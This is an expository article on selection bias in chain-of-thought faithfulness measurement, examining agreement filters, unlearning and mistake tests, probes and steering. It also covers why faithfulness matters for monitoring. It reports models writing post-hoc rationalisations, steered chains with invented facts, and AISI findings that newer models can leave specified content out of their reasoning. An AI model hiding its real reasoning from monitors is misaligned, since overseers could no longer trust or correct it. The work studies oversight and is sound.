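# Selection bias when chain-of-thought faithfulness is measured only where reasoned and direct answers agree

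## What a chain-of-thought faithfulness rate measures

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Such models "show their working", as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) puts it, and a reader can follow the steps from the question to the conclusion. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which those steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers usually measure it by testing the chain that the model wrote for each question in a set and reporting the percentage of chains that passed.

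Some researchers run such tests only on questions to which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. The percentage they publish therefore describes only those questions. Applying it to all the questions risks selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a sample differ from those outside it in a way that affects the result.

### Reasoned answers and direct answers

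OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, appears often in this research. One question asks for a good strategy to improve health. The options are (A) a high-risk lifestyle, (B) restaurant food, (C) a business trip and (D) a spa trip. The background fact supplied with the question is that rest benefits health. The correct answer is D.

Researchers can put this question to a model in two ways, both used in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025). In the first, the model writes a chain of thought from the question and the options. The researchers then show it the question, the options and the chain together and ask for a letter, which is the *reasoned answer*. In a separate run, the model sees only the question and the options and must give a letter at once, which is the *direct answer*.

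If the direct and reasoned answers to the spa question are both D, the question shows *agreement*. This means only that the two answers are the same, and neither has to be right, as Pan and Pan (2026) point out in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. Two answers of C would also agree. If the direct answer were C and the reasoned answer were D, an *agreement filter*, which keeps only questions with agreement in the estimate, would exclude the spa question.

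### What it means for a chain to be faithful

A correct answer that follows a chain of thought is not evidence that the chain produced the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints two chains that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for the spa question, both ending in answer D, the spa trip. In the first, written before the researchers trained the model towards faithfulness, the model wrote that a spa trip mainly offers aesthetic services or stress relief, which might not mean better health, but still chose it. In the second, written after that training, the model linked the spa trip to rest and rest to health.

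The earlier chain can hardly be the reason for the answer, since it argues against that answer. The later chain gives a good reason for the answer, but the model may not have chosen the answer for that reason. It could have associated spas with health as soon as it processed the options, and written a justification afterwards.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two routes for the information that determines the answer. It can pass from the prompt into the chain and from the chain into the answer, or it can go directly from the prompt to the answer. On this account, faithful reasoning takes the route through the chain. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition, under which a faithful chain accurately represents the model's underlying reasoning or contributes to it. A chain might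 describe a computation that the model would have carried out anyway, or it might carry out part of the computation, like the intermediate sums in a long multiplication. Tests of faithfulness differ in which of these they can detect.

### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

*Contextual faithfulness* means that the answer responds to changes in the written reasoning or the prompt. To test this on the spa question, a researcher might insert a mistake into the chain, such as "rest damages health", and ask for the answer again. The chain passes the test if the model no longer answers D.

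*Parametric faithfulness* means that the model's answer changes when researchers erase the content of a reasoning step from its weights, the learned numbers that store its knowledge. The researcher leaves the text of the step unchanged, trains the model to lose the information that rest promotes health, and asks for a direct answer. A change from D to another option counts as evidence that the model relied on that information.

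Contextual and parametric tests each have limitations. Tutek and colleagues argue that deleting a fact from the context, as contextual tests do, does not delete it from the model, which may recall the fact and give the same answer as before. They add that inserting a mistake can divert the model from reasoning it would otherwise have used. Sun and colleagues observe that the parametric test covers only knowledge stated in the chain, so it misses anything unstated that shaped the chain.

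The two kinds of test can give very different rates. Tutek and colleagues applied both to the same chains. For LLaMA-3-8B on OpenBookQA, 44% of chains passed the parametric test and 18% passed the mistake test. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, 22% passed the parametric test and 50% passed the mistake test.

### Proxies without a gold standard

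Nobody can look up the right result to settle such a disagreement. Sun and colleagues state that faithfulness has no gold metric because there is no ground truth about a model's underlying reasoning. They treat all six metrics in their study as proxies. Their experiments also give some reason to doubt that the proxies measure the same property. When they trained models to do better on the mistake test, scores on a test that paraphrases the chain fell in 8 of 12 configurations.

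Some researchers use human judgement as a standard. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) evaluates automatic metrics against a benchmark of chains that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful. These labels make it possible to compare different metrics, but Sun and colleagues doubt that the labels can do more than that, since a person who reads a chain cannot see the computation behind it.

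An example in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) supports the doubt, although the study concerns the importance of single steps, which is a narrower matter than faithfulness. In one solution to a competition geometry problem, a model wrote two self-checking steps that looked equally important in the text. Du and colleagues resampled the rest of the solution many times from before and after each step. The first step did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

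Artificial tasks partly solve this problem. Pan and Pan built arithmetic problems in which a program computes what the answer should become after an edit, so they could mark every model response to an edit as right or wrong. Most questions in ordinary language have no such answer key. Even where one exists, it shows only how the model responded to an edit, not how the model reached its original answer.

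For these reasons, "scored faithful" is a safer phrase than "faithful". Tutek and colleagues regard their percentage as a lower bound on true faithfulness because a faithful chain can fail their test, for instance if the erasure did not work or the model could reach the same answer by a second line of reasoning.

### The numerator and the denominator

Every published faithfulness rate is the number of chains that the test scored as faithful divided by the number of chains that the researchers included in the count. Disputes about metrics mostly concern the numerator, and Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows that it can change with the choice of classifier even when the denominator is fixed. Young used three automatic classifiers to decide whether the chain acknowledged a misleading hint in the prompt, in 10,276 cases where a model had switched its answer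 to match the hint. The classifiers gave faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% on the same data. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first of twelve under one classifier and seventh under another.

Young calculated the three rates only from cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. These were about a third of the 29,880 possible combinations of 498 questions, five kinds of hint and twelve models. That restriction is reasonable for studying whether models admit to following hints, but it means that none of the rates describes how the models reason when a hint leaves their answer unchanged.

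Other tests have different eligibility conditions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran several on overlapping material in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Their hint test covered only cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, and at least 80% of chains were unfaithful by that test in every setting. They then applied the parametric test, which requires the reasoned and direct answers to agree, to the chains that had failed the hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the eligible chains passed. For Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA with one type of hint, none of the failed chains were eligible, so no rate could be calculated.

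Pan and Pan distinguish problems with the classifier from problems with the filter. Changing the classifier changes the measurement on a fixed sample, while filtering changes the sample itself, so fixing one problem does not fix the other.

### Estimand, filtered rate and all-items rate

Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the exact quantity, in a stated population, that a study sets out to estimate. "The faithfulness of LLaMA-3-8B" is too vague to be one. "The share of chains that pass the unlearning test, among the OpenBookQA questions on which LLaMA-3-8B's reasoned and direct answers agree" is an estimand, and replacing everything after the comma with "among all the OpenBookQA questions in the test set" gives a different one. The two quantities have names of their own here:

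*Filtered rate* = chains scored faithful among the questions that pass the filter ÷ questions that pass the filter

*All-items rate* = chains scored faithful among all questions in the test set ÷ all questions in the test set

Pan and Pan define the same pair of quantities for a filter on correct answers, and the definitions apply to any rule for selecting questions. They recommend that evaluators state the population a score describes and report both rates when they can estimate them.

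A small invented case shows what is at stake. A test set has 100 questions. The model's reasoned and direct answers agree on 80 of them, and a researcher who applies the agreement filter tests the 80 chains and scores 32 as faithful. The filtered rate is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%. Nobody has tested the other 20 chains. The all-items rate depends on how many of them would have passed:

| Faithful among the 20 untested chains | Faithful among all 100 | All-items rate |
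|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32% |
| 8 | 40 | 40% |
| 20 | 52 | 52% |

The all-items rate could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. It equals the filtered rate of 40% only if the untested chains also pass at that rate, and the data from the 80 questions don't show that they do.

This range differs from the margin of error that accompanies an opinion poll, which shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 questions, 8,000 of them showing agreement and 3,200 chains scored faithful, the range would still run from 32% to 52%. The uncertainty comes from the fifth of the questions that nobody scored, and only scores for some of those questions, or an assumption about them, can reduce it. (Statisticians have formal methods for such ranges, which they call bounds.)

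Some tests, such as the unlearning test, require the reasoned and direct answers to agree. Under such a test, the 20 missing chains have no scores to collect, so a rate over all items cannot be calculated until someone defines what it would mean for those chains to pass.

The 40% figure is still correct for the 80 items it was measured on, but repeating it without that condition is a mistake.

### Why the denominator matters for monitoring

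Much of the interest in faithfulness comes from people who want to oversee AI systems by reading what the systems write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that overseers can watch chains of thought for signs of an intent to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought is useful evidence only to the extent that it is faithful.

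A monitor in deployment reads whatever chains of thought the system produces. It has no direct answers for comparison, so it cannot skip the tasks where the reasoned and direct answers would differ. A faithfulness rate measured on all questions in a test set that resembles the system's real work is therefore more useful to an overseer than a rate measured only on questions where the two answers agree.

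The same difficulty affects comparisons between developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers of the most advanced models regularly publish five indicators, including scores on a set of faithfulness tests. It leaves the choice of test to the developer so that methods can improve and are harder to game. It also notes that companies are currently hard to compare because there are no standard methods. Two companies could therefore publish the same percentage with different denominators.

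The denominator can also change from one model to the next. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a much larger set of tasks without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some architectural changes, which suggests that it will keep growing. As direct answers improve, they will probably match reasoned answers more often. Suppose a later model's reasoned and direct answers agree on 95 of the 100 questions in the invented case, and 38 of those 95 chains pass. The filtered rate is still 40%, but the all-items rate must now be between 38% and 43%. The earlier model's range was 32% to 52%, so the two filtered rates don't show whether the chains as a whole have become more faithful, less faithful or neither.

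## What agreement between the two answers shows

Some researchers use the rate of agreement to measure faithfulness. They reason that if a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought, it did not need the chain, so a high rate counts against the faithfulness of its reasoning. Others test only the chains where the two answers agree, as Tutek and colleagues do with the unlearning test.

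Taken literally, the two uses of agreement conflict. LLaMA-3-8B's reasoned and direct answers agreed on every OpenBookQA question in Tutek and colleagues' estimate, so the score would count all of those chains as unfaithful. But the unlearning test scored 44% of them as faithful.

### Agreement as a score

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, arrived at the score while looking for *post-hoc reasoning*, which a model writes after its conclusion is already fixed. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They then cut each chain off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the answer stays the same no matter how much of the chain is removed, the removed steps did not determine it.

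The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and two sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues summarised each task by the area above a curve that plots how often the shortened chain led to the same answer as the full one. An area of 0 would mean that cutting the chain never changed the answer.

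| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Area above the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The LogiQA row shows that a chain can change many answers without improving accuracy. It corrected some answers and spoiled nearly as many others.

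Cutting every chain at every sentence takes a lot of computing, so Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by removing the whole chain and checking whether the direct answer matched the reasoned one. They justified this shortcut by noting that it predicted the results of the longer tests well. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often without the chain than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, agreement rose with model size and was higher for easier sums. They concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

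That conclusion follows only if reasoning is unfaithful when the model could have reached its answer without it. Later work calls the score "unfaithfulness", but Lanham and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful in other ways.

### The score's link with accuracy

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on three families of openly available models. Some of the smallest models had the highest agreement. Pythia DPO 70M, which has 70 million parameters, was right on about 24% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. That is no better than guessing among four options, yet its two answers agreed on 99.6% of the questions.

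The model was choosing the same letter almost regardless of the question. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original files is always A, it scored 100% without a chain of thought, and shuffling the options cut this to 26%. Bentham and colleagues also tried putting the options in a different order for the direct and reasoned answers. The small model's agreement on ARC Challenge then fell to 23%. Agreement for Llama 2 70B, a far more capable model, fell only from 76% to 75%, so it was based on the content of the options.

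To remove the effect of letter preferences, Bentham and colleagues divided the agreement rate by a second rate:

*Normalised score* = share of questions with agreement ÷ share of questions on which the direct answer keeps the same letter after the options are shuffled

Across models and tasks, the raw agreement rate had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025, so a straight line accounts for 2.5% of the variation). R² was 0.74 for the normalised score and 0.862 for agreement between answers given under different orderings. The more accurate a model was on a task, the less faithful it appeared.

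Part of the relation between accuracy and the normalised score is arithmetic. The score divides how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain by how often it keeps the same letter when the options are shuffled. A model that always chooses A scores 100% ÷ 100%, or 1. A model that always finds the correct one of four options keeps its letter after only about a quarter of shuffles, so it scores 100% ÷ 25%, or 4. Reordering the options instead of dividing does not avoid the problem, because two accurate answers to a question are usually the same. If a model is right on 92% of questions with a chain and 92% without one, the two answers must agree on at least 84% of questions, whatever the chains contain.

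Bentham and colleagues warned against measuring faithfulness by how often a chain changes the answer, and rejected the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful. Their results give little support for using that rate as a measure of faithfulness by itself. A low agreement rate still shows that something about writing the chain affects the answers, but a high one may reflect only competence or a bias toward one answer letter. The criticism does not apply in the same way to researchers who use agreement only to select questions, since they need not infer anything from the agreement itself. It does raise the question of what kinds of chain are selected.

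### Four sources of agreement

A model that answers D to the spa question both with and without a chain of thought may have reasoned the same way each time. If so, when asked for an immediate answer, it internally recalls that rest benefits health, connects rest with a spa trip and chooses D. When asked to reason first, it writes those steps down. The chain would then be an accurate account of how the model found the answer, even though the model didn't need to write it out to get there.

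An easy question can also lead to the same option by different routes. Without a chain, the model might choose D because spas and health often appear together in its training text. With a chain, it might work from rest to health and base its answer on those steps. In that case, the chain produces the reasoned answer, even though the model could have reached D without it. In a clearer example from arithmetic, one chain printed by Lanham and colleagues adds 264 and 964 by splitting 964 into 900 and 64, reaching 1,164 and then 1,228. A model that writes 1,228 directly may not have used that split.

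Agreement can also mean that the model had already selected D before it began to write, and that the chain is a justification for that choice. Qwen2.5-7B's first chain about the spa question, which contains reasoning against its own answer, looks like an example.

The remaining source of agreement is chance. If a model guesses evenly among *k* options, and its two guesses are independent, the answers match with probability 1 ÷ *k*, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. When the guesses are uneven but still independent, the probability of a match is the sum, over all options, of the probability of choosing the option directly times the probability of choosing it after reasoning. For example, a model that chooses A 70% of the time and each of the other three options 10% of the time, in both conditions, matches itself by chance on 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 52% of questions.

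The reasoned and direct answers can agree by luck, and this is more common on yes-or-no questions than on questions with more options. Suppose the two answers agree on 80 of 100 questions, and that the model either can answer a question correctly, and does so both times, or picks at random both times, with every option equally likely. With four options, it can answer about 73 questions and picks at random on 27, so about 7 of the 80 agreements are luck. With two options, it can answer 60 and picks at random on 40, so 20 of the 80 agreements are luck. In the two-option case, a quarter of the chains that pass the agreement filter would come from questions where the model picked at random.

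If a model answers D both with and without a chain of thought, that agreement alone doesn't show whether the chain of thought was an accurate report, a working calculation, a rationalisation or a guess.

### Random variation in the answers

Whether the two answers to a question agree also depends on how the researcher generates them. Under *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in principle it gives the same output every time. Under *sampled decoding*, it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary.

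Suppose that on one question the model's direct answer is D with probability 60% and C with probability 40%, and that after reasoning these probabilities become 90% and 10%. Greedy decoding gives D both times, so the question passes the filter. If the researcher instead samples one direct answer and one reasoned answer, they agree with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, so the same question fails the filter in 42% of runs. Most of that instability comes from sampling rather than from the chain, since two sampled direct answers to this question would match only 52% of the time.

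Greedy decoding removes sampling variation but discards information about how close the decision was. A direct answer that favours C over D by 51% to 49% counts as firm disagreement with a reasoned answer of D. Sampling several answers and reporting the proportion that match would keep that information. Comparing the direct answers with one another would show how much disagreement arises without a chain of thought.

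Sampling settings vary between published studies, and agreement rates obtained with different settings are not directly comparable, even for the same model and questions. Lanham and colleagues sampled their chains at a temperature of 0.8 and then read off the probability of each option, so the randomness came from sampling the chain. Bentham and colleagues used the same sampling settings.

### Strong and weak beliefs

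The strength of a model's initial preference turns out to matter for both agreement and faithfulness. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters on sets of commonsense, factual and mathematical questions. They took the probabilities that a model gives to the options when it answers directly as a stand-in for its beliefs, and measured the strength of a belief by the entropy of those probabilities:

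*Entropy* = −(1 ÷ log *n*) × Σ *p* log *p*

Here *n* is the number of options, *p* is the probability of each, and the sum runs over all options. Dividing by log *n* puts the result between 0 and 1. Four options with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of about 0.12, which indicates a strong belief. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 0.92, which indicates a weak one.

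Wan and colleagues then examined how the model writes a chain separately from how it uses one. Four other language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each chain and voted on which option it supported. The researchers used these votes to check whether the chain supported the model's direct answer and whether the model's final answer followed the chain.

When a model's beliefs were strong, the chain usually supported the direct answer. It also tended to be shorter and to give fewer reasons against the other options. Models failed to follow the chain more often when their beliefs were weak. Wan and colleagues concluded that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness may not be directly related, and that belief strength could explain the apparent connection between them.

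In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues found that models ignored a chain that conflicted with their own belief more often when that belief was strong. They gave each of two models chains written by the other, using only questions where the chain supported a different option from the receiving model's direct answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, Mistral-7B followed OLMo2-7B's chains 51% of the time when its own belief was strong and 83% of the time when it was weak. With the roles reversed, the figures were 50% and 78%.

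The two findings are compatible. When a model with a strong belief writes its own chain, the chain rarely contradicts the belief, so the final answer matches both. The model then appears to follow its reasoning, although the conflicting chains suggest that it might have kept its answer regardless of the chain.

An agreement filter will therefore admit a disproportionate number of strong-belief questions, which would tend to raise the score on Wan and colleagues' measure of how well the answer follows the chain. Their measure covers only one kind of faithfulness, because it compares the answer with the text and does not establish that the text caused the answer. They also calculated the main correlations from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the relation for single questions is probably weaker. The pattern recurred for Mistral-7B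 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, and to a lesser degree for OLMo2-7B on CommonsenseQA.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning

Belief strength is measured from a model's outputs. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead looked inside the model for signs that it had settled on an answer before writing. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four two-option tasks: spotting anachronisms, making logical deductions, judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

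For each task, Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, at the last token before the chain of thought. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it went on to answer "no". The resulting direction serves as a simple *probe*. The further a new question's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

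They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the chain of thought, once with an ellipsis and once with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before the chain | Answers changed, chain removed | Answers changed, misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
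| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe could predict the eventual answer almost perfectly on anachronisms and social acceptability before the model had written any reasoning. It did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

The anachronism results also show that agreement cannot replace a test of contextual faithfulness, because a model that can reach an answer without the chain can still change that answer to follow a misleading one. Removing the chain left at least 86% of answers unchanged, but a misleading chain reversed more than half of them in every model.

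A probe may detect information that the model never uses. To check this, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote, a method known as *steering*. They compared the effect with that of equally large pushes in a random direction at right angles to the probe's. Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers in every model and task. The random pushes also had a considerable effect, which levelled off at about 50%, the rate expected from a model guessing between two options.

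Some chains written under steering supported the new answer with invented facts, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. One chain correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest, so in that case, at least, the answer did not come from the written argument.

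This is good evidence that the models had information about their answers early and that steering can make a model write a chain that supports an answer chosen in advance. It is weaker evidence about how often models do this without steering. Cox and colleagues applied steering to every token, including those that state the final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the chain. An early answer is also compatible with a faithful chain. If a model worked through the right steps internally before writing them down, the probe would still find its answer early.

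The result may not extend to models trained specifically to reason before they answer. When Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS 20B, its probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than the random pushes did. They suggest that in such models, more of the computation that determines the answer happens in the chain itself.

In these experiments, the direct answer also depended on the prompt. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 83.2% of the time with a chain and 72.4% of the time when asked to answer immediately. It must therefore have missed, without a chain, at least 13% of the questions it got right with one. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with an ellipsis, none of the 50 sampled answers changed. The ellipsis prompt kept the reasoning in its worked examples, while the immediate-answer prompt removed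 it. For the same model and questions, one study could report full agreement and another substantial disagreement, depending on which of these answers each treated as the direct one.

### Agreement as models reason more without writing

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by current standards, and newer ones can do much more without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would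 take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI used perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, to measure the better pretraining behind this ability. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to have more of this ability.

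On a fixed test, the minimum possible agreement between a model's reasoned and direct answers rises as its direct answers improve. If a model is right on 95% of questions with a chain of thought and 60% without one, its answers must agree on at least 55% of questions. If direct accuracy alone rises to 90%, they must agree on at least 85%. Harder tests have the opposite effect because they reintroduce questions that the model can answer only by writing out its reasoning. The agreement rate therefore depends on both the model and the test set, and a rise may show only that the test has become easy for the model.

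As direct accuracy rises, lucky guesses also make up a smaller share of the agreeing questions, and questions that the model can solve silently make up a larger share. On those questions, the chain might repeat the silent reasoning, reach the answer by different reasoning or justify an answer already chosen. The growth in ability does not determine which of these happens.

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that newer models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the tests don't show how often they omit content in normal use. Agreement between the reasoned and direct answers can't reveal such omissions, because a chain of thought can reach the same answer whether or not it states the real basis for it.

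## Why the unlearning test keeps only agreeing questions

Tutek and colleagues measure the effect of unlearning on the direct answer. Their result applies to the reasoned answer only if the model reaches both answers in the same way. They treat agreement as the sign that it does, so they keep only questions where the two answers agree.

### From a chain to a score

Suppose a model's chain for the spa question has two sentences, "Rest benefits health" and "A spa trip provides rest". The model answers D after writing them and also answers D directly, so the question passes the agreement filter. Tutek and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. They would train the model to make the first sentence less probable, then ask for a direct answer. They would then return to the original model and do the same with the second sentence. If the answer changes from D in either case, they score the whole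 chain as faithful:

*Chain score* = 1 if *y*ᵢ ≠ *y* for at least one step *i*, and 0 otherwise

Here *y* is the original model's direct answer, and *y*ᵢ is its direct answer after it unlearns step *i*. The filtered rate is the average chain score over the agreeing questions. Tutek and colleagues also give each step a graded score, the fall in the probability of the original answer after the model unlearns that step.

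The unlearning test removes a reasoning step through five rounds of negative preference optimisation, a training method that lowers the probability of chosen text. It targets only words that carry content, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because models in early trials often lost the ability to write out reasoning. It changes only one set of matrices in the network, which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for four steps from other chains close to their original values.

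A changed answer is evidence about a step only if the training removed what the step says and little else. Tutek and colleagues check the removal with a measure they call efficacy:

*Efficacy* = (probability of the step before unlearning − probability after) ÷ probability before

The unlearning test includes two checks for side effects. The first, *specificity*, is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the model's answer stays the same after unlearning. The second compares the model's accuracy before and after unlearning on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

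For each model and dataset, the researchers chose the learning rate (the size of the training updates) that gave the highest efficacy while keeping specificity at about 95% or more, so that on average no more than one of the 20 answers changed. In the main experiments, efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%. MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 percentage points, but they measured this for only ten chains per model and dataset.

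### The results and the strength of unlearning

Tutek and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models released in 2023 and 2024, with roughly three to eight billion parameters. The four multiple-choice datasets were ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and Sports, whose questions are about whether sentences about sport are plausible. These results come from the first version of the paper. The conference version, *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), covers five datasets.

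They also ran the mistake test on the same chains. Each cell below gives the percentage of chains that passed the unlearning test, then the percentage that passed the mistake test.

| Dataset | LLaMA-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.58 / 16.15 | 64.41 / 31.07 | 40.00 / 31.58 | 39.05 / 27.62 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.33 / 18.04 | 68.60 / 45.93 | 60.00 / 35.68 | 46.15 / 38.46 |
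| Sports | 29.31 / 29.89 | 64.88 / 65.48 | 45.26 / 36.84 | 53.99 / 52.15 |
| StrategyQA | 30.65 / 32.26 | 71.02 / 48.30 | 48.19 / 30.21 | 22.22 / 49.74 |

The unlearning rate depends heavily on how strongly the researchers unlearn each step. Phi-3 on StrategyQA had both the lowest unlearning rate in the table, 22%, and the lowest efficacy, 19%. In a trial on 30 StrategyQA questions, doubling the learning rate raised the share of chains scored faithful from 17% to 53%. Tutek and colleagues rejected the higher learning rate because it changed too many unrelated answers.

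Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 across their trials between efficacy and the share of chains scored faithful. They interpret this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, since the answer changes more often when the model loses more of the step. The correlation would also be high if stronger training simply disturbed the model more.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They repeated the experiment with the same code, then replaced each step with an unrelated sentence of similar length from another chain. In another condition, they shuffled the words of each step. The table gives the average share of chains for which unlearning changed the direct answer.

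| Model | Real step | Unrelated sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

When asked which object refracts light, the model answered eyeglasses. Unlearning the step about eyeglasses changed that answer, but so did unlearning an unrelated sentence about how long something takes to decompose. For the 70-billion-parameter model, unlearning real steps had hardly more effect than unlearning unrelated ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues reused the 8-billion-parameter model's learning rates, which may not have suited the larger model. They also caution that subtracting the control rate from the original rate may not isolate the effect of the erased knowledge, because some sentences disturb a model more than others.

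The scoring rule makes it easier for a chain to pass by accident. According to Mitsuhashi and colleagues, a chain passes if the answer changes after any of the five rounds of training on any of its steps. If each step of an eight-step chain had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, the chain would pass about 34% of the time. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that longer chains passed more often, as did longer unrelated and shuffled text.

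The rates for single steps suggest that some answers are easy to change. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed the answer for 20% of steps and 40% of chains. If the chains were about equally long, unlearning a single step changed the answer for about half the steps in a passing chain, on average. Those steps may state overlapping information, or the answer may have been so unstable that almost any training would have changed it.

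Tutek and colleagues also asked 15 students to rate how well the steps supported the model's answer in 100 examples. The ratings correlated only weakly with the graded scores (0.15). They conclude that the steps a model relies on need not look convincing to people. The low correlation could also arise partly from changes unrelated to what the steps say.

### The argument for the filter

The case for excluding disagreeing questions rests on three premises:

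1. The test records changes in the direct answer only.
2. A change in the direct answer is evidence about the reasoned answer only if the model reaches both by the same reasoning.
3. Agreement between the two answers shows that the model used the same reasoning for both.

In the paper's Limitations section, Tutek and colleagues write that "one can confidently claim both instances of the model use the same reasoning" only where the answers agree. By "instances" they mean the model when it answers directly and the model when it writes a chain of thought first.

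The researchers had a good reason to choose direct answers. If they left the original chain in the prompt, a model that had lost the fact about rest and health could read it there and still answer D. But their general framework also allows the altered model to write a new chain and answer after it. The new chain cannot simply restore the erased fact, and the researchers can compare one reasoned answer with another. The filter therefore results from this version of the test rather than from parametric faithfulness in general.

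Tutek and colleagues examined chains written after unlearning. They used GPT-4o-mini to label whether the old and new chains supported different answers, and it labelled 67% to 94% of cases as different, depending on the model and dataset. However, they included only cases in which the altered model's direct and reasoned answers had both changed and agreed with each other. A chain usually supports the answer that follows it, so selecting chains with changed answers made a high percentage likely. The result shows that unlearning can affect written reasoning as well as direct answers, but not how often it does so across all questions.

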